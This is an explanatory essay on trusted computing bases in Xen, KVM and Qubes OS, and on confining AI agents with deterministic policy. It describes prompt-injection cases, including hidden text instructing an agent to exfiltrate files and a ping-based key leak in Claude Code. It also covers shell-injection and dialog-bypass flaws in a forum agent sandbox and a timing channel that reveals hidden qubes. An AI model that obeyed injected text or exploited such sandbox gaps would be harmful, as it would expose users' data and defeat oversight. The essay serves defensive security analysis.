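# Keeping the trusted computing base small: hypervisors, dom0 and the isolation of AI components

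## What a trusted computing base is, and where the hypervisor and dom0 sit in it

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the system to stay secure. A flaw in the TCB can undo every protection the system offers, whereas the TCB limits the damage from flaws elsewhere. The idea took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when the US military wanted computers that could hold secrets at several levels of classification. It now also applies to AI agents, programs in which a language model issues commands to a computer. Someone who does not trust the model can run the agent in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system, and rely on the software underneath to confine it. On the open-source platform Xen, that software consists mainly of the hypervisor, a thin layer that divides the physical machine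 into virtual ones, and dom0, a privileged virtual machine that manages the others. Both are part of the TCB, because they have to keep the agent confined whatever the model does.

### Two definitions

The classic definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), usually known as the Orange Book, which was used to grade commercial systems that might handle classified information. It defines the TCB as everything in a computer, from the chips to the programs, that works together to enforce a security policy. A security policy is a set of rules about who may read or change what. The Orange Book adds that enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance, so even a flawless TCB can fail to enforce the intended policy if those parameters are wrong.

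This definition assumes one system with one policy, so it fits poorly when several parties who don't trust each other share a machine. Murray, Milos and Hand (2008), in *Improving Xen Security through Disaggregation*, therefore defined the TCB of a subsystem S as the set of components that S "trusts not to violate the security of S". This refined an earlier definition by Hohmuth and colleagues, which counted every component on which S depends.

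A disk driver illustrates the difference between depending on a component and trusting it. Say a virtual machine, S, uses a disk driver that runs in another virtual machine. S depends on the driver, because if the driver stops, S cannot reach its files. If S encrypts every block and attaches an integrity check before handing it over, and does not share the key, the driver handles only ciphertext. The driver can still lose or scramble the data, and S will detect the scrambling, but the driver cannot read S's files or forge new contents for them. The driver therefore belongs to S's TCB under the older definition but not under the newer one.

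That verdict depends on what "security" covers. Murray and colleagues include confidentiality and integrity but leave out availability, arguing that someone can always switch off a physical machine in a data centre and no software can prevent it. For a system that has to keep running, such as a hospital's, the TCB would also have to include the disk driver.

The relative definition also requires saying whose security is at stake. The operating system inside a virtual machine is part of the TCB of every program that runs there, but not of programs in other virtual machines. When the virtual machine holds an AI agent, the S that people usually care about is everything outside it, including the user's files and the other virtual machines. The agent's own operating system is not part of the TCB for that S, even if it has many vulnerabilities.

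A component is trusted if its failure hurts you, whether or not anyone has a good reason to rely on it. The term misleads newcomers because it sounds like praise. A component is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance because somebody has reviewed it, tested it hard or proved it correct. Most operating system kernels are trusted by everything that runs on them, but their steady stream of security patches shows that they are far from trustworthy. A designer can close the gap by improving the trusted code or reducing the amount of it.

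### The reference monitor and the case for a small TCB

The argument for a small trusted computing base goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The report introduced the reference monitor, an abstract machine that checks every access by subjects (users and running programs) to objects (files, memory, devices) against a list of what the subject may do. The Orange Book repeats Anderson's three requirements for any real mechanism that implements it: it must be tamperproof, it must be invoked on every access, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

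The monitor has to be small so that a reviewer can verify the other two requirements, that its check always runs and that nobody can tamper with it. The reviewer has to rule out every path around the check and every instruction that could overwrite it. Any code that runs with the same privilege as the monitor could in principle contain either, so the reviewer has to read all of that code, including the parts that have nothing to do with access control.

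Testing cannot make up for a TCB that is too large to read. The Department of Defense observed that no test of something as complex as a computer system is truly exhaustive, so a later attack may always succeed. It therefore placed systems with protection added after they were built, whose TCB extends over much of the system, in the lower classes of its scale. The scale ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1. From class B3 upwards, developers had to put significant engineering into simplifying the TCB and removing modules that were not critical to protection. Class A1 also required a formal specification and a documented mapping from it to the source code.

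The Orange Book also had to cover systems that fell short of this standard. Many commercial systems had no "security kernel", Anderson's term for a compact implementation of the reference monitor. The Orange Book therefore used the broader term "trusted computing base" for a system's protection machinery, whether or not it included a security kernel. On a general-purpose machine, the TCB may include the entire operating system. A TCB that fails the requirement of smallness is still a TCB, but nobody can check it.

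### What a hypervisor does

A hypervisor can be seen as an attempt to put a small reference monitor beneath large operating systems that nobody is going to rewrite. It divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, or guests, and keeps them apart. Its subjects are whole guests, and its objects are memory, processor time and devices.

The hypervisor's authority comes from the processor. Chips of the x86 family, which run most PCs and servers, have four privilege levels, or rings. Code in ring 0 has full control of the machine, and only code there can execute privileged instructions. An ordinary operating system runs its kernel in ring 0 and applications in ring 3. *Xen and the Art of Virtualization* (Barham, Dragovic and colleagues, 2003) describes a design that puts Xen in ring 0 and moves the guests' kernels to ring 1. A guest kernel that needs a privileged instruction has to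 make a hypercall, which is to a hypervisor what a system call is to an ordinary kernel. The hypercall triggers a software trap that passes control to Xen, which validates the request before carrying it out. Guest kernels have to be modified to work this way, a technique known as paravirtualisation. For Linux, the changes came to about 3,000 lines.

Intel and AMD later added virtualisation support to their processors, which let unmodified operating systems run as guests. *kvm* (Kivity, Kamay and colleagues, 2007) describes the main addition, a guest mode with its own full set of rings. When a guest does something that the hypervisor has set the processor to intercept, the processor leaves guest mode, reports the reason and returns control to the hypervisor.

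Isolation between guests depends on controlling their access to memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor converts into physical ones using page tables. Any software that can write to a page table can map any page in the machine, including one that belongs to another guest. Xen's original design therefore gave each guest read-only access to its own page tables and accepted changes only by hypercall. For each change, Xen checked that the guest owned the page it wanted to map and that the new entry did not make a page table writable. To do this, it kept a type and a reference count for every frame, which is a page-sized block of physical memory. A frame could serve as a page table or as writable memory, but not both at once, and could switch only after its count fell to zero. Newer processors offer a second stage of translation, controlled by the hypervisor, from the addresses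 a guest treats as physical to the real ones, so the hypervisor no longer needs to check each page table entry.

A guest also needs a disk and a network card, or something that behaves like them. One way to supply these is device emulation, in which software, usually QEMU, imitates real hardware closely enough for the guest's ordinary driver to work. The guest writes to what look like the registers of a network card, the hypervisor intercepts the write, and QEMU reproduces what a real card would have done. QEMU's *Security* documentation describes the emulated devices as an attack surface, meaning a set of interfaces through which an attacker can send input to trusted code. A bug in an emulated device may let a malicious guest run code inside the QEMU process on the host, which is called a VM escape. The project treats such bugs as security flaws only in configurations that use hardware virtualisation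 and one of a short list of machine types. Much of the remaining emulation code is old and was written without hostile guests in mind.

The other way is a split driver, which doesn't imitate a real device. A simple front end in the guest passes requests to a back end in a virtual machine that can reach the real device. The two communicate through a ring, a circular queue in shared memory. The guest uses a grant table to list the pages it shares, and each entry gives the page, the virtual machine that may map it and the kind of access allowed. An event channel, which carries a single bit, alerts the other side that something is waiting.

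Either way, the chain ends at a physical device, and processor rings do not control which memory a device can access. Most devices use direct memory access (DMA), in which a driver gives the device an address and the device reads or writes memory there without going through the processor or its page tables. A driver that supplies the wrong address, by accident or on purpose, can make a disk controller overwrite any memory in the machine.

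Disk encryption keeps the driver from reading what S has stored, but a driver that can direct DMA at S's memory can read the key, so encryption alone doesn't keep the driver out of S's TCB. An IOMMU is hardware that can prevent this by limiting which memory a device can reach, much as page tables limit a program. If trusted code configures the IOMMU, the driver stays outside the TCB. Without an IOMMU, Murray and colleagues conclude, the TCB has to include the driver, and therefore the whole Linux kernel in which it runs.

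### What dom0 is, and why it exists

On Xen, that kernel is dom0's. "Domain" is Xen's word for a running virtual machine, and domain 0 is the one that Xen starts automatically at boot. According to the Xen Project's *Introduction*, it is normally both the control domain, which creates and manages the other virtual machines, and the hardware domain, which drives the devices and handles the guests' input and output. Xen itself can communicate with serial ports and with devices within the processor, such as the IOMMU, but it has no drivers for disks or network cards. The Xen Project describes dom0 as an ordinary virtual machine to which Xen grants full permissions by default. It usually runs a full Linux system.

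Barham and colleagues put management in dom0 to separate policy from mechanism. The hypervisor has to switch the processor between guests, but it doesn't have to decide how much time each guest should get. Such decisions can become complicated, and the designers thought they belonged in management software running on an ordinary operating system, away from the most privileged code in the machine. To build a new virtual machine, for example, a program has to read a kernel image from disk, parse it, obtain memory, copy the image in, construct the first page tables and set the processor's registers. The designers wanted a compact and robust hypervisor, and they judged this work too complicated to include in it. In 2003 Xen itself still filtered network packets and translated disk addresses, but by 2008 the back ends for both usually ran in dom0 too.

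This was sensible by Anderson's standard, and it kept the hypervisor small, at about 101,000 lines of code in Xen 3.1 by Murray and colleagues' count. It did much less to keep the TCB small. Dom0 has to write into a guest's memory to build the guest, and Xen permits this through direct foreign mapping, an operation that lets dom0 map any frame of any virtual machine. In the Xen of that time, every process with administrator rights in dom0 could use the operation, so all of those processes belonged to the TCB of every guest. An administrator could start another such process at any moment, so the TCB had no fixed size. The dom0 kernel alone had 1.5 million lines of code, with up to 2.4 million more for its drivers.

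So the code had left the hypervisor but kept its power over the guests, and only that power matters for the TCB. A component leaves S's TCB when it can no longer read or alter S. Moving it to a less privileged ring or a separate virtual machine helps only if it also loses the rights that let it do so. Murray and colleagues applied this by moving the code that builds virtual machines into a small virtual machine of its own and withdrawing the privilege from dom0's user programs.

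### KVM, where Linux plays both parts

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, avoids Xen's division of work between the hypervisor and dom0. When asked on the Linux kernel mailing list why anyone should prefer KVM to Xen, its author Kivity (2006) put "architectural simplicity" first. Linux already had a memory manager and a scheduler, so KVM could use those instead of splitting both jobs between a hypervisor and dom0. A KVM virtual machine is a Linux process, so an administrator can monitor or kill it with the same commands as any other process.

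A KVM guest runs in a loop with three levels. At the innermost level, the processor executes the guest's code directly until an event such as an interrupt or memory fault occurs. The Linux kernel then handles the event and resumes the guest. If the guest was trying to reach a device, the kernel instead returns control to an ordinary program outside the kernel, usually QEMU, which emulates the device and then calls the kernel to resume the guest.

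| Job | Xen | KVM |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing memory and processor time | Hypervisor | Linux host kernel |
| Driving physical devices | Dom0's kernel | Linux host kernel |
| Creating virtual machines | Management tools in dom0 | An ordinary process, through the device file /dev/kvm |
| Presenting virtual devices | Back ends or QEMU, usually in dom0 | The virtual machine's own process, usually QEMU |

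Kivity also listed a "much smaller codebase" among KVM's advantages. That is a fair description of what KVM added to Linux in 2006, but it leaves out nearly all of the TCB, which includes the host kernel because it controls all memory and every device and can read any guest. KVM has no dom0 because the host kernel does dom0's work at the highest privilege.

A QEMU process belongs to its own guest's TCB, because it has that guest's memory mapped into its own, but it need not belong to any other guest's. The QEMU project tells operators to run each process as an unprivileged user and confine it with Linux access controls, so that it can reach only what its guest could already reach. A guest that breaks into such a process gains little directly, but the project acknowledges that it can then make system calls to the host kernel, which gives it far more to attack than the virtual machine did.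 On Xen, by contrast, a QEMU process that ran with administrator rights in an undivided dom0 would have been in the TCB of every guest on the machine.

### Qubes and qrexec

Qubes OS is a desktop system that uses Xen to keep a person's activities in separate compartments, such as one for online banking and another for untrusted downloads. Qubes OS's *Glossary* calls these compartments qubes. Every qube is currently a Xen virtual machine, though the term is not tied to that technology. Dom0 is the administrative qube. It runs the desktop environment and the window manager and has no network connection, and Qubes OS's *Getting started* guide says that a compromise of dom0 would be "game over". Isolated qubes still need to exchange files and start programs in one another, and they do this through qrexec, which Qubes OS's *Qrexec* page describes as a framework for remote procedure calls. When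 one qube requests a named service in another, such as copying a file, dom0 checks a policy that can allow the call, refuse it or have dom0 ask the user. As Qubes OS's *Qrexec v2 (deprecated)* notes, dom0 also supplies the name of the calling qube, so one qube cannot impersonate another. The receiving program must also be secure, because any vulnerability in it can compromise the qube that runs it. Qrexec is thus a reference monitor for requests between virtual machines, and it is subject to the Orange Book's condition that such a mechanism protects only as well as the rules written for it.

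### Three ways to measure a TCB

People usually measure a TCB in lines of code, on the reasoning that larger programs contain more bugs, and the counts can be compared across systems. But it is hard to decide which lines to count. Qubes OS's *Security-critical code* page puts its TCB at hundreds of thousands of lines of C, against tens of millions for Windows, Linux or macOS. Yet the dom0 kernel that Murray and colleagues measured in 2008 already had 1.5 million lines without its drivers. The Qubes figure can hardly include a whole Linux kernel, and presumably covers the parts that an attacker in a qube could reach. If so, the count is defensible, but it leaves out other code that could do harm if it went wrong.

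Murray and colleagues thought the line count insufficient and proposed two further measures. One is the size of the interface, which depends on how many functions untrusted code can call and how hard their arguments are to check. A pointer to a region of memory is much harder to validate than an integer that identifies a virtual machine, and a mistake in the validating code is likely to give an attacker a way in. They cite a study by Basili and Perricone in which larger modules unexpectedly had lower error rates. Basili and Perricone suggested that interface errors are spread evenly across modules, whatever their size.

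If that is right, adding code to a TCB can make it safer. Suppose a task has a privileged step, then a calculation on the result, then a second privileged step that uses both. If the calculation runs outside the TCB, the trusted code has to check the inputs to each privileged step and the outcome of the calculation. It even has to check the result of its own first step, because untrusted code has handled it. If the calculation is moved inside, the trusted code only has to check inputs from outside. The move makes the TCB larger by the length of the calculation but removes several places where an attacker could interfere, a trade-off Murray and colleagues would accept.

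Their other measure is the amount of state behind the interface, meaning whatever the TCB retains from one call that changes how it handles the next. Paired operations, such as lock and unlock, are a typical source of trouble, because someone has to work out what happens if a caller unlocks first, locks twice, or calls another operation in between. The number of possible test cases grows factorially with the number of such operations. Three operations can occur in 6 orders and ten in 3,628,800, even if each occurs only once. Murray and colleagues recommend atomic functions, which do the whole job in one call and keep no state that affects later calls.

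Xen's original handling of page tables shows how hard that advice is to follow. Xen keeps each frame's type and reference count between hypercalls, and a guest can pin a frame as a page table and later unpin it, which is the kind of pair of operations that Murray and colleagues discourage. Barham and colleagues had to ensure that a guest could not use unpin requests to get around the reference count. They accepted the extra state because letting guests use the real page tables was faster than having Xen keep copies synchronized.

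Improving one of these measures can also worsen another. For example, replacing every sequence of privileged steps with a single atomic call removes state, but adds functions to the interface and lines of code to implement them.

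## AI agents on Qubes OS: trusting the hypervisor's policy instead of the model

An AI agent runs a language model in a loop, in which the model reads the user's request, calls a tool such as a shell or a browser, reads the result and picks the next call. To keep the agent from doing damage, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful actions or have software outside the model block them. Relying on training puts the model in the TCB, because the protection fails whenever the model misjudges a request. With outside enforcement, the TCB contains the enforcing software and everything it runs on instead of the model. On Qubes OS, that means Xen, dom0 and the qrexec policy.

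### Why a model makes a poor reference monitor

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls a TCB that contains a language model probabilistic. It compares such a TCB with the no-execute bit, a processor feature that stops programs from running data as code and would be of little use if it worked only most of the time. A model that guards access might refuse 99% of unauthorised requests, but an attacker would look for the other 1%. That search can be efficient because models compute with continuous numbers, so optimisation methods can find harmless-looking text that produces the wrong decision.

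Nobody can prove that a model will always obey a policy. A proof needs a formal specification to check the code against, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that none exists for a model acting as a guard. Such a specification would have to define which actions the model should allow after which sequence of events.

Removing a model's randomness does not make it a reliable guard, because a guard has to behave predictably on every input, including those that nobody has tried. An operator can make a model repeatable by having it always choose its most likely next word, so that the same input gives the same output. But the attacker chooses the input, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a small change to it can still lead a repeatable model to a prohibited action.

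Agents read other people's text, so attackers can choose their input. A web page, an email or a source file can contain instructions addressed to the model, an attack called prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a researcher who asks an agent to summarise several papers. One paper contains white text on a white background that tells the agent to read sensitive files and send them away. The model receives the user's request and the hidden text as one stream of tokens, the small units it divides text into. Markers that label one part as an instruction are also tokens, so an attacker can write them.

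From this, Bhattarai and Vu derive a theorem that if a system separates commands from data only by their content, some hostile text has a non-zero probability of passing for a command. Their proof is a sketch, and it more or less assumes that an attacker can cross any boundary a model has learned. It also sets no lower limit on the probability, which might be one in ten or one in a billion. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee from training alone, but the remaining danger has to be measured.

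*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an operating system treats a program, without assuming that it will behave well, and checking each of its actions from outside the model. When the model misbehaves, the outside check can refuse the resulting request whether the cause is an injected instruction, an honest mistake or a bad objective learned in training. The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the TCB, so every interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile use, as a kernel has to withstand any system call.

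Bhattarai and Vu define this check precisely. The developer fixes a finite set of actions *A*, a type system *T* for their parameters and a set of policy rules. A function σ takes an action, its parameters and the context (who is asking, in which session, with what data) and returns "allow" or "deny". The model can only propose an action. Ordinary code evaluates σ, and a trusted adapter carries out whatever σ allows. If that code is correct and no path leads around it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is outside *A* or that σ denies. The guarantee depends heavily on that condition, as the first of the Qubes designs below shows.

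### How a small error rate grows

Suppose that a model wrongly permits a fraction *p* of hostile requests, and that an attacker makes *n* requests whose outcomes are independent. Each request fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker's chance of success passes one half at the 69th request. Better training might cut *p* to 0.001, which would lower the chance over 100 requests to just under 10%, but over 1,000 requests it would again be about 63%. If a model is ten times as reliable, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which software can generate with little effort.

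Real attempts are not independent, so the success rate climbs more slowly than the formula implies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan on a now older Anthropic model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred 63%. With *p* = 0.047, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The results are lower probably because 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases, and repeating an attack that the model always resists gains nothing.

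The rate also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, the next version, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Even the perfect score in the coding environment doesn't establish that the model can be fully trusted, because if the 200 attempts were independent trials, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level.

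In ordinary code, by contrast, once an attacker finds the input that triggers a bug, *p* is 1 for that input and every further attempt works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which required human approval for many shell commands that could send data out but let `ping` run without it. Instructions hidden in a source file could make the agent read secret keys and pass them to `ping` as part of an internet address. When the computer looked up the address, it sent the keys to the attacker's server.

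The attack got past both the model and the rule, and anyone who knew of the gap in the rule could have used it every time. But the gap was a single entry on a list. A developer can find that entry, delete it and confirm that `ping` now needs approval. After a successful injection, nobody can point to the part of the model that failed, and retraining against one wording leaves the attacker free to try another. Deterministic code therefore has an advantage, provided there is little enough of it that somebody can find the bugs.

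### An agent in one qube and a script in dom0

*A Reasonably Secure Agentic System*, a post on the Qubes forum, applies the argument to OpenClaw, an agent program formerly called Clawdbot. The agent runs in a qube named sys-clawd, which has network access and holds the keys for the model's online service but contains no private files. The user's existing qubes do the work. A script in dom0 sits between them and turns the agent's requests into commands. According to the post, the agent is "physically incapable" of breaching the TCB, and malicious text has "no path to execution".

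The script reads a line of text with fields for an action, the name of a target qube and a parameter. It accepts three actions and rejects everything else.

| Action | What happens in the target qube | Account used |
|---|---|---|
| open-url | The default browser opens the parameter as a web address | Ordinary user |
| search | Firefox searches for the parameter | Ordinary user |
| install-app | The package manager installs the software that the parameter names | Root, which has full control of the qube |

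The list of actions, a finite set *A* in Bhattarai and Vu's terms, works as described in the post. If someone tricks the agent into requesting an action called "delete everything", the script finds no match and stops. The script also checks that the name of the target qube contains only letters, digits and hyphens.

It has no *T*, however, and never checks the parameter. The script inserts the parameter into a command and passes the result, as a single string, to `qvm-run`, the Qubes program that runs commands in other qubes. Qubes OS's *qvm-run* manual explains that a shell in the target qube interprets such a string, and it calls this method "less safe" because the caller has to quote or escape special characters, some of which can end a quotation or begin a new command. The script puts quotation marks around the parameter for open-url and search, but the parameter can itself contain a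 quotation mark. For install-app, the script adds no quotation marks. Text from the agent can therefore run as a command in the target qube, and for install-app it runs as root. This makes the post's claim false, because the agent can send the destructive command as a parameter and have it run, even though it fails as an action.

The injected command runs in the target qube, not in dom0, because dom0's shell inserts the parameter without interpreting it. But the agent also chooses the target, and the name check would allow a qube that holds passwords, even though the post describes the user's vault as out of reach. Keeping that qube off would not protect it, because `qvm-run` starts a stopped qube by default. The check also accepts a name that begins with a hyphen, which `qvm-run` could interpret as one of its own options.

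The first step in the repair is for the script to pass the program's name and each of its arguments to `qvm-run` separately, so that no shell interprets them and a quotation mark has no special meaning. The install-app action joins two commands with shell syntax, so it would need two calls.

Separate arguments are not enough for install-app, because a package manager may still read a parameter as an option, and packages run their own set-up code as root. The script should accept only package names and target qubes from short lists that the user has approved, and only well-formed web addresses.

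For many requests, dom0 needs no script. The qrexec policy can let sys-clawd call a named service directly in the target qube, which then handles the untrusted text with far less power than dom0 has. Qubes OS recommends this kind of delegation. The forum design adds only about twenty lines to dom0, but those lines run with authority over every qube and process text that an attacker may have written.

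### What the confirmation dialog shows

The post's second line of defence is the user. Under its policy file, dom0 always allows the custom.ClawdRead service but has to ask the user before allowing custom.ClawdWrite. An attacker who took over sys-clawd could then only make dialogs appear on the screen.

The protection this gives depends on what the dialog contains. Qubes OS's *qrexec-policy-agent* documentation lists what dom0 passes to the program that draws the dialog: the calling qube, the service, the service's argument, the possible targets, a suggested target and some icons. The list doesn't include the data that the caller sends on standard input, which is where this design puts the action, the target qube and the parameter. An older version of Qubes OS's code for the dialog has fields for the source, the operation and the target, but none for the content of the request.

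In the forum design, the user would therefore see a request from sys-clawd to call custom.ClawdWrite in dom0. The dialog would be the same for opening a video in one qube and installing software as root in another. For install-app, the script displays a desktop notification with the package and the qube, but only after the user has approved the call, and the script continues without waiting for a reply.

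The agent may also be able to avoid the dialog. The post leaves out the files that connect the two services to the script. If both services run the same script, the agent can request an installation through custom.ClawdRead, and dom0 will allow it without showing the dialog, because dom0 applies the policy by service name before the script reads the action. To prevent this, each action needs its own service and script.

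Glama's *Salt Bridge* page describes another agent system for Qubes that handles the target better. The agent calls a service in dom0 and passes the target qube's name as the argument. The policy can check that argument, and it has one line for every permitted pair of service and qube. The script then checks the name again against a list in dom0 and requires it to begin with a letter. A confirmation dialog, in a design that used one, would also receive the name. Qubes OS guarantees that a service argument contains no spaces or slashes, so it can hold a qube's name but not a web address.

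Salt Bridge itself has no confirmation for individual commands. The agent may run anything as root in any qube on the list, and the project warns that anyone who takes over the agent's qube also takes over every listed qube. The list is a cruder limit than the forum script's three actions, but it is easier to state correctly because it guarantees nothing about what happens inside the listed qubes.

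A more informative dialog would help only to a limited extent. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) observes that people tend to consult AI assistants on matters they only partly understand, which makes it hard for them to notice a harmful addition to a plausible command. The security firm calls the result a human rubber stamp. The Qubes OS project advises against writing too many "ask" rules for much the same reason, since users make fewer mistakes when they face fewer decisions.

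### qubes-mcp and the tagged qubes

In the second forum design, the user makes one decision in advance about which qubes the agent may control. *Autonomous AI agents inside a Qubes-isolated sandbox* (Schose, 2026) presents qubes-mcp, a server that gives an agent tools for creating and running qubes. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and runs in its own qube, mcp-control. The agent can run any command as root inside the permitted qubes.

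Those qubes share a tag, a label that dom0 keeps for each qube and that policy rules can use in place of a name. Qubes OS's *RPC policies* page gives the example of a user who wants qubes tagged "work" to exchange files only with one another. One rule allows copying from "work" to "work", and the next denies copying from "work" to anywhere. Dom0 reads the rules from the top and applies the first that matches, so if the two were swapped, the work qubes could not copy files to each other.

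qubes-mcp uses the tag "ai-managed", which the operator sets in dom0. The policy forbids the agent to add or remove tags. When the agent creates a qube, the service in dom0 attaches the tag as part of the same operation, checks the result and undoes the creation if something went wrong. The agent can therefore add new qubes to the set it manages, but not existing ones. These restrictions depend on dom0, since whoever controls it can rewrite the tags and the policy.

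By 25 May 2026, the agent's requests passed through nine services in dom0. They list the tagged qubes, read and change a qube's properties, create and clone qubes, create disposable ones for a single task, start, stop or delete qubes, and attach and detach devices. One property names the template that supplies a qube's software, and another names the qube that provides its network connection. If the agent could set these properties freely, it could connect a tagged qube to an untagged one without changing any tags, so the script checks such references before it applies a change.

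The agent cannot see untagged qubes. If it queries a qube called "banking", it gets "not found" whether the qube doesn't exist or merely lacks the tag. An ordinary refusal would confirm that the qube exists, and the names of a person's qubes can reveal a lot about that person.

The agent may move disks, USB devices and microphones between tagged qubes, but dom0 blocks PCI passthrough, which gives a qube direct control of a device such as a network card. Schose says only that passthrough involves a different trust model. The likely reason is that a PCI device can access memory directly, so the design would have to rely on the IOMMU to contain hardware the agent controls.

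All tagged qubes reach the internet through a single router qube. The operator decides in dom0 whether that router connects to the ordinary firewall, the anonymity network Tor, a VPN or nothing. The agent can change the router's own firewall rules, so the operator controls the route data takes but not which data leaves or where it ends up.

Schose then posted the design, which had grown from nine services to eleven, to the Qubes developers' mailing list in *qubes-mcp design review* (2026). Marek Marczykowski-Górecki of Invisible Things Lab, a long-standing Qubes developer, replied that some of the services might be unnecessary. The policy can already restrict many administrative calls to qubes with a given tag. One line of policy can let mcp-control start only tagged qubes, and a built-in setting can tag every qube that mcp-control creates.

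Using fewer scripts would shrink the TCB. Each script runs in dom0 with authority over all qubes, so a bug in one can bypass the tag restrictions, whereas a policy line relies on a rule engine that every Qubes user already trusts. One of the scripts was written because tag rules appeared not to work when the agent tried to delete disposable qubes. Marczykowski-Górecki suspected that the qubes had already deleted themselves, or were still running and so could not be deleted, though he did not rule out a bug in Qubes. If he is right, the project moved a check from the policy into new code because of a misunderstanding.

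Some scripts are harder to avoid because the policy can permit the agent to change a property but cannot restrict the new value. A rule such as "connect this qube to the router or to nothing" therefore needs its own code. Marczykowski-Górecki also doubted that the design could hide qubes completely. Looking up a name that doesn't exist takes less time than looking up a qube and then checking its tag, so an agent that measured the delay might learn whether a hidden qube exists. He did not know whether the difference was large enough to measure in practice.

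His question about file copying is more fundamental. The design lets any tagged qube send files to any other without confirmation, and he asked whether Schose really wanted that, or only copying to and from mcp-control. The agent has root in all the tagged qubes and can move data freely among them, so they are effectively one security compartment spread across several virtual machines. If an attacker hijacks the agent through a web page while it works in one qube, the attacker can use all of them.

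### What a policy cannot judge

Both forum designs check whether the agent is allowed to do something, but not whether doing it is a good idea. A reply to *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System* raised this objection. The post's policy allows reads and asks only about changes, so it would let an agent read a password file without asking.

Fixing one badly drawn boundary would not solve the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their code. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and block access to everything else in the user's account. The next request would need a different policy. Qubes can grant or refuse a network connection to the qube that runs the browser, but it can't set rules for individual issues or comment boxes. Once the qube is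 connected, posting the comment and deleting the project look the same from dom0. A lower layer is harder to attack partly because it does less, but doing less also leaves it with less information about what an action means.

The usual reply is that training and enforcement serve different purposes. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish what a model is inclined to do from what it is permitted to do. If a model has permission to send email, their architecture would let a cruel one through, because only the model or a person can judge the content. But even a perfectly aligned model cannot tell who wrote the text it is reading, so alignment doesn't replace a check on its permissions. They conclude that deterministic enforcement is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

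## Standard Xen: what an attacker gains by taking over dom0

The Qubes designs confine an agent only while dom0 is uncompromised, because dom0 holds the policy, the tags and the scripts. On a standard Xen server, a single Linux system usually does all of dom0's work. An attacker who gains root (administrator) access to that system can read and alter every guest on the machine without exploiting a bug in the hypervisor.

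### Dom0's powers over a guest

Xen stops an ordinary guest from mapping another guest's pages without permission, but it exempts dom0 because dom0 has to build the guests. A program in dom0 can open privcmd, the privileged command driver in dom0's kernel, and specify a guest and a frame of physical memory. Xen then adds that frame to the program's page tables, and the program can read or change it like its own memory. The program can copy all of the guest's memory this way, including every password and encryption key in it. The guest's operating system isn't involved, so it can't block or log the access.

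Linux still includes the privcmd driver. The Xen Project's *Linux kernel double free in Xen privcmd driver* (2026) describes a bug that let root bypass kernel lockdown, a Linux mode that limits what even root can do to the kernel. The project doesn't treat the bug's other effects, such as a crash, as security problems, because only root can trigger the bug.

Dom0 can also control a guest's processor. While a guest is waiting to run, Xen keeps its register contents in memory, and Murray and colleagues point out that dom0 can read them with one hypercall and overwrite them with another. One register holds the address of the guest's next instruction. An attacker who has written code into the guest's memory can replace that address with the address of the code, and the guest will run the code when it resumes. Dom0 still creates and manages guests through privileged hypercalls, which the Xen Project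 calls domctl operations in its June 2026 advisory *domctl lock open to abuse*.

An attacker who controls dom0 can also corrupt a guest before it starts. Dom0 builds guests from kernel images that it keeps as unencrypted files, so the attacker can change an image, and the next guest built from it will run the attacker's kernel.

Dom0's drivers can also reach guests' memory through DMA. An IOMMU can block this access, but it adds little protection when dom0 is undivided, because a program there can request that Xen map the page. Murray and colleagues expected the IOMMU to improve security only once the code that builds guests had been moved out of dom0.

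A guest's disk and network traffic usually also pass through dom0. The disk back end has to read and write the guest's disk, and a packet sniffer on dom0's software bridge can capture whatever the guest sends. Murray and colleagues recommend that guests encrypt their disk and network traffic. Encryption protects this data in their modified Xen, but in standard Xen a program in dom0 can read the key from the guest's memory.

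### Why the TCB has no fixed size

Murray and colleagues worked out a guest's TCB by asking which code can use these powers. The TCB includes the hypervisor because it runs in the most privileged ring, and dom0's kernel because it can make privileged hypercalls. It also includes the program that builds guests, since that program fills the guest's memory and sets its registers. In Xen 3.1, the builder was a library inside xend, a management program written in Python. A bug in xend or the Python interpreter could change what the builder wrote, so both were also in the TCB.

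The domain builder reached a guest's memory through privcmd, which was open to every process with root rights in dom0. Every such process, even a backup tool or a temperature monitor, was therefore part of every guest's trusted computing base (TCB). A private route for the builder could have kept these processes out. Even a minimal dom0 had about 1.1 million lines of code outside the kernel, nearly all of it in the C library and Python.

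Murray and colleagues call the resulting trusted computing base "indefinitely large and dynamic", because the administrator can add programs to dom0 at any time. A careful administrator can install very little there, which reduces the number of bugs an attacker might find, but the guest's owner still has no way to confirm that dom0 will stay small.

### Reading a secret when nothing has malfunctioned

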